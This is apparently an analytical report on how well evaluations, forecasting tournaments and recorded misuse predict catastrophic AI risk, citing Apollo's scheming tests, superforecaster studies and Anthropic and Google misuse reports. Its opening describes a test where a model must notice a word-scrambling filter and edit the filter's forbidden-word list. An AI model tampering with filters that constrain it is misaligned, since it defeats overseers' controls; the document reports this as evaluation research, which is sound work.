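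In one of the earlier tests, a model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambled that word. The model had to notice this and edit the filter's list of forbidden words. The easy version explained the filter and named the file, while the hard version gave no hint.

Apollo looked for a warning level on the earlier tests that models would reach before they scored highly on scheming. Many of the levels it tried missed models that later scored highly. The easy versions of the tests had some predictive value, but the hard ones were useless or misleading, probably because they depended on one unexpected insight. Very capable models could score zero because they didn't consider that something might be altering their words.

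Apollo considers the predictions clearly inadequate for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing the ability itself where possible. But the set of tests was small, and the scheming tests measured a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. A stand-in for laboratory skill may predict better, because growing harmless cells involves much the same work as growing dangerous ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict how much it would help people, based on earlier trials with older models. This would save months, but researchers have run few large trials so far. With five trials and five benchmarks, a formula can fit the past results perfectly and still be useless for predicting how much the next model would help.

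### Chains of smaller steps

Another reply is to divide a catastrophe into steps and ask about each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, because nobody can build a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI itself. Tetlock and colleagues similarly defend short-term questions about naval clashes as possible early warnings of a major war.

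This helps with the first two conditions. In CUSP's Time Capsule, for example, the models had to predict when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use on which the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A developer that planned its safeguards around these forecasts would have been late.

But accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't necessarily show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how high they thought the long-term risk was.

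The 38 questions also show that a forecaster can score well on rare events by always predicting no change. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that did this, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would do very badly in a year when such an event did happen. On AI progress, where a lot did change, superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% from the experts.

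Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes as "elusive".

Evaluators can also divide an attack into steps and measure how often a model, or a person with its help, completes each one. If there are five steps and each has an 80% success rate, the whole attack has a 33% chance of success. If each has a 60% success rate, the chance is 8%. Moderate uncertainty about each step therefore becomes fourfold uncertainty about whether the whole attack succeeds.

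This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one attempt at each. A real attacker can repeat a failed step, pay someone else to do it or find a route that avoids it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues more generally that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose a chain of steps gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysts overlooked an easier route with a 1% chance of success. That possibility adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

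*Probing the Improbable* suggests checking a theory of large disasters against smaller, more common ones. This could work for cyberattacks, which range from trivial to serious. It works poorly for biological attacks, because a record with only one deadly incident is compatible with almost any theory.

### Recorded misuse as a natural experiment

Real misuse of AI models provides some of the evidence that evaluators can't get by running experiments themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. In an earlier study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

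These cases involve real intentions and real targets, and nobody wrote them to fit a test. But the better a model's safeguards work, the less the record shows about what the model can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that none of the operations used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt at distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. This is weak evidence about what those models could do for a criminal, because Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Fable reached the public only about two months after Mythos Preview.

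The record also leaves out attackers nobody caught. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, so the sample may over-represent careless attackers. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no accounts to monitor.

It is often unclear how much the AI contributed. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed the two-factor login of a widely used administration tool. The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) records that Google stopped the attack before the criminals could use the exploit on a large scale. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, but didn't identify the model. The case shows that some model available to criminals could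 help with such an attack, but not which developer should tighten its safeguards or whether the criminals could have managed without AI.

Garrity tried to measure the effect on a larger scale. Attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that the claims about it were exaggerated. However, the 1,061 are mostly flaws that researchers found and reported to get them fixed. A flaw that a criminal finds with AI will usually appear in the statistics without any mention of AI.

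The overall totals are ambiguous too. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. The first increase could be evidence that AI is helping attackers, but the larger second increase could be evidence that it is helping defenders more.

These figures are also late and subject to revision. Evidence of an attack can emerge months or years after the flaw is published, and Charrier and colleagues warn that their counts may change as investigators discover past incidents. Random variation also makes small effects hard to detect. If exploited zero-days rose by 30% in a year, from 90 to 117, the increase would just miss the usual level of statistical significance, even if every incident were independent. Bioterrorism incidents occur about once a year, so an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly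 24 years of records before the change and 24 after it.

Recorded misuse is therefore better for confirming a danger than for giving early warning of one. Google published its case on 11 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days autonomously. Anthropic got that result on its own computers, without waiting for criminal misuse.
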